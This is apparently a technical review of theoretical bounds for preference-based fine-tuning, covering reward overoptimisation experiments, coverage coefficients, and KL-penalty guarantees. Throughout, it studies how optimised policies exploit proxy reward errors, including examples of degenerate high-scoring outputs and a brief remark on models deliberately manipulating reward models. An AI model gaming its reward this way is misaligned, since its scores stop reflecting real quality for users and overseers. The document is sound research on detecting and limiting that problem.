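# Theoretical guarantees for preference-based fine-tuning: which ones are informative

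## Reward overoptimisation as it is measured

Preference-based fine-tuning trains a language model on people's judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model to these judgements and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. That score is a proxy reward. It stands in for the true reward, the actual quality of a response, which nobody can compute directly.

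Many papers prove bounds on how good the fine-tuned model must be, given assumptions about the data and the reward model. A bound is vacuous if it is no tighter than what the reward scale already implies, such as an error of at most 3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Early in training, the proxy and true quality rise together. With enough further optimisation, the proxy keeps rising while true quality flattens and then falls, which is called reward overoptimisation. To be useful in practice, a bound has to cover this later regime, either by limiting how far true quality can fall or by giving an amount of optimisation that is still safe.

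### The gold-reward experiments

Measuring how true quality changes during training takes many human labels, because the effects are small and must be measured many times. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold reward, whose scores they defined as the truth. They generated 100,000 comparisons by sampling pairs of responses to the same prompt and marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised a policy (the language model being trained, with 1.2 billion parameters in most runs) against each proxy and recorded its proxy and gold scores.

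The experiments used two optimisation methods. Best-of-N leaves the model unchanged, samples N responses and returns the one with the highest proxy score. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning (RL) algorithm for this purpose, and it updates the model. For both methods, the measure of optimisation was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy, also known as the reference policy. This divergence is the average log-ratio of new to old probability over responses from the new policy, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. For best-of-N, the experiments used the formula log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives a divergence of about 6 nats for N = 1,000 and about 10 for N = 60,000.

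Write d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. The fitted curves are

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

RL: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy's size and training data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the best-of-N peak at d = α/2β, with a gain of α²/4β. The gain is back at zero at d = α/β, which is four times the KL of the peak. The RL curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain equals βd, and reaches zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL. On these fits, a run that overshoots the best KL by a factor of four to seven throws away everything it had gained.

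The best-of-N form is unusually well supported for an empirical law. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to N = 1,000, before running the experiment at N = 60,000, where it held. The RL form is less well supported. Its slope at d = 0 is infinite, so it cannot be right near the origin. Gao and colleagues kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted worse, extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter.

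Larger proxies overoptimise less, and the coefficients change smoothly with proxy size. For RL, a single α fits all sizes and only β varies. More preference data also helps, though less regularly, and below about 2,000 comparisons proxies of every size stayed close to chance. A policy of 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

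RLHF systems usually subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point. Gao and colleagues varied that multiple and found that the penalty raised the proxy reward reached at a given KL but did not measurably improve the gold reward there. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty in effect worked like early stopping. They warn that this result could be sensitive to hyperparameters, and they ran all their other RL experiments with the penalty set to zero. The penalty is still useful when the alternative is a collapse, but a well-chosen stopping time would have given at least as much true quality at the same KL.

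Suppose the proxy equals the true reward X plus noise Z, where X and Z are independent and normal with mean zero. Among responses with proxy score s, the expected true reward is then s · Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)). For positive s, this is smaller than s, so the proxy overstates the gain, but it still increases with s, so this kind of noise cannot make gold reward rise and then fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to distribution shift: the optimised policy produces responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, and the link between proxy and gold reward is weaker for such responses. A bound that treats reward error as well-behaved noise of fixed size would therefore miss the decline.

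### Methods without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and related methods fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without training a separate reward model. The log-ratio of policy to reference probability, times a constant, serves as an implicit reward. The training loss measures how badly differences in this reward predict which response people preferred. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether these methods overoptimise too. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, at seven regularisation strengths each. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

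Quality rose and then fell as KL increased under all three losses. The smallest model moved furthest from the reference and deteriorated almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. With loose regularisation, quality peaked after about a quarter of one pass through the data and then fell as KL kept rising. This early peak matters in practice because training ordinarily lasts a full pass.

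Gao's RL formula fitted these win rates with half the root-mean-square error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the best-of-N form, fitted about as well as Gao's RL formula. The data therefore support a rise and fall on the scale of √KL, but they don't show which of these two formulas describes it. Each evaluation used 256 prompts, so a single win rate has a standard error of around three percentage points, which makes it hard to tell two similar curves apart.

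Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to a loss function that very different policies can minimise. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and in the dataset the first beats the second once and loses to it once. The DPO loss then constrains only the ratio between the probabilities of those two. A policy that splits its probability evenly between them minimises the loss, but so does one that puts almost all of its probability on the third response, which appears in no comparison. Consistent with this, the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs had no discernible relation to win rate among models of the same size.

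### Results on newer models

Work since 2025 has found the same pattern in newer model families. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-N design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, mainly to learn how the attainable gain depends on the number of comparisons. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes proxy reward rising while true quality degrades, especially when preference data are scarce. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which used a Llama 3 gold model, the decline began earlier in PPO when the proxy was less accurate.

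The usual remedy is to collect fresh preferences on the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model. Under Gao's RL formula, if k rounds each cover a distance d/k and the coefficients stay the same, the total gain is d(α − β log d + β log k), which is βd log k more than from a single round. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of PPO on a policy of 410 million parameters, with a gold model of 7 billion and proxies of 70 and 160 million. The gap between proxy and gold narrowed with each round, and the improvement tailed off after about three, roughly as a logarithm does. A small amount of overoptimisation persisted.

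The details fit the formula less well. It assumes that each round continues from the last policy, but in Wolf and colleagues' runs this was the worst choice, because a policy that had once overoptimised rarely recovered. Restarting from the original model each time, with all the preference data pooled, worked best. However, their rounds ran well past the peak, which the formula's short steps would avoid.

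The most surprising recent result is that a more accurate judge can train a weaker policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used language models as judges that read two stories and output which is better. The judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, were trained on labels from a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. They were then used to train Qwen3 policies with online DPO, in which the judge compares fresh pairs from the current policy. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate at every size, but judges that answered directly produced the policy with the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. With one reasoning judge, the policy's gold rating, on an Elo scale like that of chess, rose to 803 and then fell to 501. Among checkpoints of a single judge, one with 79.2% accuracy trained a stronger policy than a later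 one with 82.3%.

The two kinds of judge also differed in training method, and the gold judge answers directly, so part of the advantage may come from habits shared with the gold judge. The comparison between checkpoints is harder to explain away, and other work has also found that accuracy only weakly predicts policy performance. In *R-Align* (2026), the label accuracy of generative reward models correlated at only 0.37 with the performance of the policies trained with them. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and best-of-16 results across 113 reward models. With PPO, results levelled off once the reward model was moderately good, and they dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy. Best-of-16 moves the policy by less than 2 nats, and PPO can move it much further, so accuracy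 on a fixed set of responses is plausibly informative only while the policy stays close to them.

### Realistic values of KL and reward error

Many bounds on fine-tuning depend on the KL divergence of the final policy and the reward model's error on responses from the reference policy.

For best-of-N, the formula gives KL directly. For trained policies, published figures differ by more than two orders of magnitude. Wolf and colleagues used a very weak penalty and compared methods between 50 and 200 nats; in their first round, the gold score collapsed beyond about 200. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) reports values below 1 for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on helpfulness data, both with PPO and with GRPO, a related algorithm run there without a penalty for diverging from the reference. Units may explain part of the difference, because training code can log KL either summed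 over a response, as bounds on the distribution of whole responses require, or averaged per token. An average of 0.74 nats per token would come to 148 nats over a 200-token response.

| Method | KL from the starting policy (nats) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 1.8 | formula, for the N in Malik and colleagues |
| Best-of-1,000 | 5.9 | Gao and colleagues |
| Best-of-8,192 | 8.0 | Aouad and colleagues |
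| Best-of-60,000 | 10.0 | Gao and colleagues |
| PPO, 410M policy | 50–200, collapse beyond about 200 | Wolf and colleagues |
| PPO, 1.5B policy | about 0.43, possibly per token | *Beyond Importance Sampling* |
| GRPO, 1.5B policy | 0.25 rising to 0.74, possibly per token | *Beyond Importance Sampling* |
| Online DPO, 4B policy | 0.06–0.89 at peak quality, smoothed values | Raychev and colleagues |

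The online DPO range comes from a sweep over regularisation strength. Reducing the strength from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122, so these runs had not reached the point where weaker regularisation starts to lower the rating.

Reward error takes more work, because most papers report accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model picks the labelled winner. Bounds use ε, the root-mean-square difference between proxy and true reward, here with rewards between 0 and 1. A rough conversion is possible. Suppose that for a given prompt the true reward and the proxy score are jointly normal with correlation ρ. The differences between two independent responses then have the same correlation, and they agree in sign with probability a = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. After the best linear rescaling of the proxy, the remaining error is σ√(1 − ρ²), where σ is the standard deviation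 of the true reward. Solving the first relation for ρ and substituting gives

ε = σ sin(πa)

The error is σ at chance accuracy and zero at perfect accuracy. The last column below assumes σ = 0.2, compared with 0.29 for rewards spread evenly over the whole scale.

| Reward model and labels | Accuracy | Implied ε |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained 4B judge, gold labels (Raychev and colleagues) | 60% | 0.19 |
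| Generative reward models, HelpSteer3 benchmark (*R-Align*) | 73–76% | 0.14–0.15 |
| 32B gold judge, Reddit votes (Raychev and colleagues) | 79% | 0.12 |
| Trained 4B reasoning judge, gold labels (Raychev and colleagues) | 83% | 0.10 |

An ε between 0.1 and 0.2 is therefore a fair working range, though it could be too high or too low. Noisy labels make a reward model look worse than it is. When Aouad and colleagues drew labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, under which the better response wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)) if its reward is higher by z, 33.6% of the labels were reversed, so a perfect reward model would have scored 66.4%. Datasets can also make a reward model look better than it is, because they often keep only pairs with a clear winner, as the Reddit story data do by filtering on vote margins. Those pairs are easier to rank than two random responses from one policy.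 The conversion does not apply to the best score in Malik and colleagues' benchmark, 84.1%, because most of the benchmark's questions require picking one correct response from four.

### Limits of the measured curves

A gold reward model is a stand-in for people, and Gao and colleagues say their design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what humans want. In one of their examples, best-of-10 answered the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" with "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-30,000 returned a sentence about potholes damaging vehicles, which the gold model scored higher, at 0.55. Raychev and colleagues found a similar problem on a larger scale, with 94% of the stories at the peak gold rating in one of their better runs beginning with the same line. When they had a different model compare the best outputs of the two kinds of judge, the kind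 that the gold rating favoured won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. Quality as judged by people might well peak earlier than the gold score does.

Using a gold reward model in place of human annotators probably also makes proxy reward models look better than they would with human labels. The proxy and gold models usually share an architecture or a model family, and the labels in Gao's experiments contained no noise, whereas real annotators disagree with one another and with themselves.

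A good fit is not a guarantee either. A theorem would hold for every case that meets its assumptions, including cases nobody has run. Finding α and β for a new setup requires measuring gold reward along the curve, which practitioners can't do. The curves are also averages over many prompts, and individual prompts can behave quite differently, as the riddle shows. Gao and colleagues add that their laws may break down for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which theirs could not.

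The experiments limit how tight such a theorem can be. When both methods optimise the same proxy, RL takes far more KL than best-of-N to produce the same rise or fall in gold reward. Two policies can therefore have the same KL and the same reward error on the reference distribution but differ widely in true quality. A bound that depends only on those two quantities has the same value for both policies, so it must be loose for at least one.

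## Coverage: how reward-model accuracy carries over to a new policy

Because of distribution shift, a kind of response that made up a thousandth of the reward model's training data can become the new policy's usual answer. The reward model's accuracy on its training data carries over to the new policy only if that data covers the new policy's responses well. Most of the theory of preference-based fine-tuning quantifies this with the same inequality.

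### The change-of-measure inequality

Fix a prompt, and let e(y) = r̂(y) − r*(y) be the proxy's error on response y, which is the proxy reward minus the true reward. Its root-mean-square under the reference policy π_ref is ε. The quantity of interest is its average under the new policy π. Write w(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y) for the factor by which fine-tuning has raised the probability of y. An average under π is the same as an average under π_ref with weights w:

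E_π[e] = Σ π(y) e(y) = Σ π_ref(y) w(y) e(y) = E_ref[w·e]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares:

|E_ref[w·e]| ≤ √E_ref[w²] · √E_ref[e²]

The last factor is ε. The other is the square root of E_ref[w²] = E_π[w], which is the coverage coefficient C. Therefore

|E_π[r̂] − E_π[r*]| ≤ √C · ε

The only condition is that π gives no probability to responses that π_ref cannot produce. Language models that sample from the full softmax meet this condition because they give every response some probability.

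*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) uses this step and also lets the prompts change. It shows that √C is at most the product of two factors, one for the shift in prompts and one for the shift in policy. If coding questions make up 10% of the labelled prompts and 40% of the prompts in use, the prompt factor is √(0.4²/0.1 + 0.6²/0.9) = √2, so the shift in prompts alone makes the bound 41% larger.

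Suboptimality is the true reward of a comparison policy minus that of the learned policy, and a bound on it uses the inequality twice. Suppose the learned policy π̂ has at least as much proxy reward as a comparison policy π*. Then π* can be truly better only if the proxy underrates π* or overrates π̂, so

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ √C(π*) · ε + √C(π̂) · ε

where J is the average true reward. Anyone stating the theorem can pick a well-covered π*. The coverage of π̂ depends on where the optimiser went, and pessimistic algorithms, which prefer responses whose reward is high even under unfavourable estimates, exist to control it.

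Preference labels reveal only differences in reward. Adding a constant to the proxy on one prompt leaves its fit to the labels unchanged but alters ε. Bounding the error in the gain over the reference policy removes this problem. The proxy gain minus the true gain is E_ref[(w − 1)e]. Since w − 1 averages to zero under π_ref, subtracting the mean error from e makes no difference, and Cauchy–Schwarz gives

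|proxy gain − true gain| ≤ σ_e · √χ²

where σ_e is the standard deviation of the error under π_ref and χ² = C − 1 is the χ² divergence of the new policy from the reference. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, prove this centred form for robot planners that search against a learned reward. It is zero when the policy has not moved, whereas √C·ε still equals ε there. They also find the error that makes it exact, which is one proportional to w − 1: the proxy overrates each response in proportion to the extra weight the policy gives it.

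Best-of-N illustrates that error. Let u be the share of reference responses that score below a given one. If scores are continuous, u is uniform on [0,1] and the best of N draws has density w = N·u^(N−1). Integrating w² gives C = N²/(2N − 1), which is 256/31, or about 8.3, for N = 16. With σ_e = 0.1, the worst-case proxy is within 0.04 of the truth (up to a constant) on the lowest-scoring 87% of responses, but it overrates the very top by 0.56. It therefore overstates the gain from best-of-16 by 0.27. Such a reward model is easy to imagine, since overrating a few odd responses at the top of its range is enough.

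Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, restate the bound in terms of the correlation ρ between proxy and true reward on reference responses, which also removes the proxy's arbitrary scale. Measure both rewards in standard deviations. The proxy is then ρ times the true reward plus a remainder with standard deviation √(1 − ρ²), and the remainder contributes at most √(1 − ρ²)·√χ² to the proxy gain. Rearranging gives

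true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · (proxy gain − √(1 − ρ²) · √χ²)

They propose maximising the right-hand side directly, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same objective.

### The bound at realistic divergences

Training code usually reports KL rather than C, but KL puts a floor under C. By Jensen's inequality,

C = E_π[exp(log w)] ≥ exp(E_π[log w]) = exp(KL)

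At 10 nats, √C is therefore at least e⁵, or about 148. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the average error can't exceed 1 anyway, and the inequality adds nothing unless ε is below about 0.007. With a reward spread of 0.2, the earlier conversion from accuracy to error shows that a reward model would need to rank 98.9% of random response pairs correctly to reach that threshold. The most accurate model in that comparison ranked 83% correctly.

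| Policy | KL (nats) | C | √C | √C·ε at ε = 0.1 | ε at which the bound reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| Best-of-16 | 1.8 | 8.3 | 2.9 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 5.9 | 500 | 22 | 2.2 | 0.045 |
| Best-of-60,000 | 10.0 | 30,000 | 173 | 17 | 0.006 |
| Any policy at 10 nats | 10 | at least 22,000 | at least 148 | at least 15 | at most 0.007 |
| Any policy at 50 nats | 50 | at least 5 × 10²¹ | at least 7 × 10¹⁰ | at least 7 × 10⁹ | at most 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |

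For best-of-N, the bound reaches 1 near N = 200 if ε is 0.1 and near N = 50 if ε is 0.2.

The lower bound exp(KL) is close to C for best-of-N, where the bound is about N/e and C is about N/2. For a trained policy, C may be far larger than the bound. If fine-tuning shifts the probabilities of many tokens slightly and roughly independently, log w is a sum of many small terms and is approximately normal, so C is about exp(2·KL). At a KL of 10 nats, √C would then be about 22,000, compared with 148 from the lower bound.

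The bound is more likely to be informative for lightly trained policies. Raychev and colleagues' online DPO runs peaked at a KL divergence of 0.06 to 0.89 nats. Under the normal approximation, 0.89 nats gives √C = 2.4 and an informative bound of 0.24 at ε = 0.1. For Wolf and colleagues' PPO runs, at 50 to 200 nats, no plausible reward model would be accurate enough to make the bound informative.

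A bound below 1 can still be too weak to show that fine-tuning helped. For example, ε = 0.1 corresponds to a correlation of 0.87 between proxy and true reward and a true-reward standard deviation of 0.2. If proxy scores are normal, best-of-16 raises the proxy by 1.77 standard deviations, and Laidlaw's inequality guarantees a true gain of at least 0.10. If proxy and true reward are jointly normal, the actual gain is 0.31. At best-of-40, the guaranteed gain is slightly negative, while the actual gain in the jointly normal case rises to 0.37.

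### Average, worst-case and feature coverage

The coefficient C averages w over π's responses, so a response that π almost never gives hardly affects it unless its weight is extreme. Worst-case coverage, C∞, is the largest value of w over all responses. It is never smaller than C and can be much larger. For example, raising a single response's probability from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶ adds about 1 to C but makes C∞ at least a million.

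Results about sampling often need C∞ because it determines how many reference draws are needed to imitate π by rejection sampling. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show that best-of-N attains the best possible dependence on ε when C∞ is bounded but can fall short when only C is bounded. C and C∞ are equal in one common case, where responses are either right or wrong. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, the policy that samples only from its correct solutions has C = C∞ = 20.

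Even the average can exaggerate. Suppose a policy gives 1% of its probability to one response whose reference probability is one in 100 million. The KL divergence is only about 0.13 nats, yet C is about 10,000 and √C·ε is 10 at ε = 0.1. The true damage is much smaller, because the reward on that response is wrong by at most 1 and the response appears 1% of the time. Handling such cases separately repairs the bound. For any threshold M,

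|E_π[e]| ≤ P_π(w > M) + √M · ε

because each error above the threshold is at most 1 and the remaining responses contribute at most M to C. In the example, M = 1 gives 0.11. The repair does not help when the bulk of the policy has moved. With normally distributed log w at 10 nats and ε = 0.1, the right-hand side never drops below 1, whatever M is.

Both C and C∞ treat responses as unrelated, so that a reward model could be wrong in any way about a sentence it has never met. Real reward models generalise from similar responses. Feature coverage allows for this by assuming that the reward is linear in d known features φ(y). The error is then linear too, e(y) = v·φ(y) for some fixed vector v. Let Σ = E_ref[φφᵀ], and let φ̄ be the average feature vector under π. Then ε² = vᵀΣv, and another use of Cauchy–Schwarz gives

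|E_π[e]| = |v·φ̄| ≤ ε · √(φ̄ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ̄)

The coefficient φ̄ᵀΣ⁻¹φ̄ never exceeds C and is often much smaller. Suppose a policy always returns the same typical 200-token reference response, and the reference model assigns each token a log-probability of about −1 nat. Then C is one over the response's probability, or about e²⁰⁰. The feature coefficient, averaged over possible choices of that reference response, is exactly d, the number of features. This is far smaller than e²⁰⁰, but at ε = 0.1, √d·ε still exceeds 1 once there are more than 100 features, and the final layer of a large model has thousands.

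Linearity is also a strong assumption. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the early guarantee stated with feature coverage improves on the ratio-based coefficients but applies only to linear models. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) likewise defines a generalised coverage using the covariance of features. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) defines coverage for any chosen class of reward functions, as the factor by which squared error within the class can grow between the data policy and the target policy. With no restriction on the class, this factor is C∞, so all the improvement comes from assumptions about the reward.

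No such assumption helps when the data lack a feature. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) notes that if the pool of data to be labelled misses a feature direction that the optimal policy uses, no labelling strategy can recover that direction from labels alone. For example, if none of a reward model's training responses contained a table, the model cannot have learned from their labels whether people like tables.

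### A matching lower bound

No analysis or algorithm can remove the factor √C in the worst case. Huang and colleagues prove this for any algorithm that works from the reference policy and the reward model. Fix a prompt and a reference policy, and take any C of at least 16 that some policy attains. There is then a true reward, a reward model with error at most ε, and a comparison policy with coverage at most C, for which the algorithm's suboptimality is at least

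¼ · √(C·ε²)

In the proof, the reward model always returns zero, so the algorithm learns nothing from it. An adversary picks the true reward after seeing the algorithm's output policy. If that policy has moved far from the reference (coverage above C/8), the adversary assigns low reward to the responses it has moved toward, and the reference policy beats it by the stated margin. If the policy has stayed close to the reference, the adversary assigns high reward to responses the policy rarely produces, and a policy concentrated on those responses earns more.

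The adversary's rewards can fall outside the range 0 to 1, but a smaller example keeps them within it. Suppose 4% of the reference policy's responses to a prompt cite a source, and the reward model scores every response 0.5. The true reward is 0.5 for responses without a citation, and either 1 for all responses with one or 0 for all of them. In both cases ε = √(0.04 × 0.5²) = 0.1. If responses with citations are worth 0, an algorithm that cites with probability p falls 0.5p short of a policy that never cites. If they are worth 1, it falls 0.5(1 − p) short of a policy that always cites. One of these losses is at least 0.25, which is half of √C·ε because the policy that always cites has C = 25. The same argument works whenever √C·ε is at most 0.5.

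A theorem whose only inputs are ε and C therefore cannot improve on √C·ε by more than a constant factor, and any guarantee that holds for every reward model with error ε must assume coverage. This doesn't show how much a typical reward model loses. In both constructions, the reward model fails to capture the one distinction that matters. With 90,000 comparisons, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, about 6,900 would pair a response that has a citation with one that doesn't, and a trained reward model would surely learn which people prefer.

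This blind spot becomes more plausible as C grows. At 10 nats, C is at least 22,000. A group of responses that makes up 1/22,000 of the reference policy would be compared with responses outside the group in only about eight of those 90,000 comparisons. A reward model could be wrong about the whole group and perfect everywhere else with ε no larger than 0.007.

### How far errors line up with the policy's shift

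The centred bound is exact only if the error lines up perfectly with the policy's shift, and a natural reply is that real errors won't. One can make this reply precise. Let κ be the correlation, over reference responses, between the error e and the weight w. Then

proxy gain − true gain = κ · σ_e · √χ²

with no inequality, and the bound is the case κ = 1. Errors that have nothing to do with the policy's shift have κ = 0 and leave the proxy gain equal to the true gain.

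A policy optimised against the proxy favours overrated responses, so even well-behaved noise gives a positive κ. If truth and noise are independent and normal with equal variance, κ is 0.46 for best-of-16. The bound is then about twice the actual error, which is reasonably tight for a worst-case result. At best-of-1,000, κ falls to 0.10 because the policy concentrates on a small fraction of responses, where normal noise grows more slowly than w. The range of the reward also limits κ. With σ_e = 0.1, an error proportional to w − 1 would have to exceed 1 at the top score once N passes about 50, which is impossible when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

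Experiments on language models show that κ depends heavily on the reward model. Huang and colleagues applied best-of-8,192 to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with responses from the small model Phi-3-Mini. With continuous scores, √C is 64, so the bound is vacuous unless ε is below 0.016. Accuracy relative to the reference policy fell by 5.6% with the smallest of four reward models and rose by 13.1% with the largest. On one problem they examined closely, using responses from another small model, the largest reward model gave a correct answer the highest score, so more samples could only help, despite its errors on other responses. Huang and colleagues accept that their assumptions may be too pessimistic in such cases.

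Laidlaw and colleagues found the opposite in an RLHF test with a gold reward model. Proxy and gold rewards correlated on the reference policy's responses, but the correlation broke down when RL optimised the proxy without regularisation, and true reward fell from 16.4 to 9.2. With the best penalty strength, true reward rose to 16.9 under a χ² penalty and 16.8 under a KL penalty. The proxy therefore had large errors that RL could exploit without regularisation.

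Bakshi and Bose's robot experiments measure the same thing in simulation, with planners that compare 256 candidate plans at each step. Picking the single best plan gives √χ² of about 16. Harder search reduced true return by up to 76%, while the learned rewards still agreed with 75–97% of held-out preference labels. With human labels, the robot never opened a drawer in 20 runs, although the policy its search started from opened it in 10 out of 10. Those rewards came from hundreds or a few thousand labels, so the size of these effects may differ for language models. Still, accuracy on held-out pairs was a poor guide to κ. The reply is right that κ = 1 is too pessimistic for many reward models, but it doesn't give a smaller value that anyone could rely on in advance.

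### Estimating coverage in language models

Anyone with access to both language-model policies can compute w exactly for any response by scoring it under each and taking the ratio. But C, the average of w over samples from π, is hard to estimate because w has a heavy tail. If log w is normal and KL is 10 nats, responses with log w near 30 dominate the average, and only about four samples in a million are that extreme. A thousand samples would usually give an estimate that is far too low. KL is easier to estimate because it is an average of log w, which has a much milder tail. Practitioners can therefore use the measured KL to show that the bound is vacuous much more easily than they can show that it is not.

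The other input, the squared reward error, is even harder to estimate. Tang and colleagues note that it typically can't be determined from preference labels, because it depends on the true reward. A gold-reward experiment avoids this problem because e is known for every response, and one can calculate κ directly from the gap between proxy and gold gains. The result is specific to the proxy, gold model and optimiser used.

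*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the known ratios to weight each labelled pair in the reward model's loss by how much likelier the pair is under the current policy. This makes the reward model fit best where the policy now is, without new labels. The effective sample size still depends on coverage. For n weighted pairs, it is roughly n divided by the mean squared weight, which is n/C² because each pair contains two responses. At the coverage of best-of-16, 90,000 comparisons would be equivalent to about 1,300, fewer than the 2,000 below which Gao and colleagues' reward models stayed close to chance. Labelling the current policy's own responses costs more but avoids this reduction, because it brings C back to 1.

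## What the KL penalty guarantees and what it does not

Developers add a KL penalty to keep the policy close to the reference, hoping that it will then produce responses the reward model scores accurately. How much protection this gives depends on how wrong the reward model can be on rare responses.

### Errors within a fixed range

By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any set of responses differs between the policy and the reference by at most √(KL/2). If a quantity always lies in an interval of width M, moving from one policy to the other changes its average by at most

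M√(KL/2)

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, applies this to the error e = r̂ − r*. The average error changes by exactly the proxy gain minus the true gain. If both rewards are between 0 and 1, the error is between −1 and 1, so M is at most 2.

This bound depends on the errors only through their range, so it is no tighter for a reward model that is nearly always right. It is also vacuous from 2 nats onward, whatever M is, because the average error can't change by more than M anyway. Best-of-N reaches 2 nats at N = 20.

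Pinsker's inequality is more useful when applied directly to the true reward. True reward has M = 1, so it can fall by at most √(KL/2), however bad the proxy is. At the KL values where Raychev and colleagues' online DPO runs peaked, 0.06 to 0.89 nats, this bound is 0.17 to 0.67. Limiting KL to 0.02 nats would cap both losses and gains in true reward at 0.1.

These are upper bounds, and a policy further from the reference can have a smaller error. Wahi gives an example with three responses that are equally likely under the reference and all have a true reward of 0. The proxy overrates one of them by 1. A policy 0.280 nats from the reference that mostly avoids this response has an average error of 0.15, while a policy 0.013 nats away that slightly favours it has an average error of 0.4.

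### Errors with Gaussian tails

A stronger assumption about rare errors gives a much better bound. Call the error sub-Gaussian with parameter τ if, for every λ,

log E_ref[exp(λ(e − ē))] ≤ λ²τ²/2

where ē is the mean error under the reference policy. A normal distribution with standard deviation τ satisfies this with equality, so the assumption says roughly that large errors are no more common than under that normal distribution.

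To derive the bound, take any λ > 0 and consider the policy proportional to π_ref·exp(λe). The KL divergence from π to this policy can't be negative. Writing that out gives

λ·E_π[e] ≤ KL + log E_ref[exp(λe)]

where KL is the divergence of π from the reference. Subtracting λē from both sides, applying the sub-Gaussian condition and dividing by λ gives

E_π[e] − ē ≤ KL/λ + λτ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2·KL)/τ, where it equals

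τ√(2·KL)

Applying the same argument to −e bounds the change in the other direction. Errors in an interval of width M are always sub-Gaussian with τ = M/2, and substituting this value of τ recovers the Pinsker bound.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the inequality for the reward itself. If the reward is sub-Gaussian under the reference policy, no training algorithm can raise it by more than τ√(2·KL). This bound is proportional to √KL, the scale on which Gao and colleagues plotted their curves. Tails somewhat heavier than Gaussian, such as exponential ones, add a term proportional to KL to the bound.

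For small moves from the reference, χ² is about 2·KL, so the centred coverage bound σ_e√χ² is already close to σ_e√(2·KL). In effect, the sub-Gaussian assumption extends the KL formula to large moves, where χ² grows exponentially.

| Policy | KL (nats) | Coverage bound, σ_e = 0.1 | Sub-Gaussian bound, τ = 0.1 | Pinsker bound, M = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.6 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| Best-of-16 | 1.8 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 1.9 |
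| Best-of-1,000 | 5.9 | 2.2 | 0.34 | 3.4 |
| Best-of-60,000 | 10.0 | 17 | 0.45 | 4.5 |
| Any policy at 50 nats | 50 | at least 7 × 10⁹ | 1.0 | 10 |

A sub-Gaussian error with τ = 0.1 is a far stronger condition than a root-mean-square error of 0.1, so the sub-Gaussian column does not by itself solve the problem of vacuous bounds. Suppose a reward model is perfect except on 1% of reference responses, which it overrates by 1. Then ε is 0.1, but the smallest valid τ is 0.33. A policy can give only the overrated responses with a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats, from the reference. This raises the average error by 0.99, which is as much as the bound allows with τ = 0.33.

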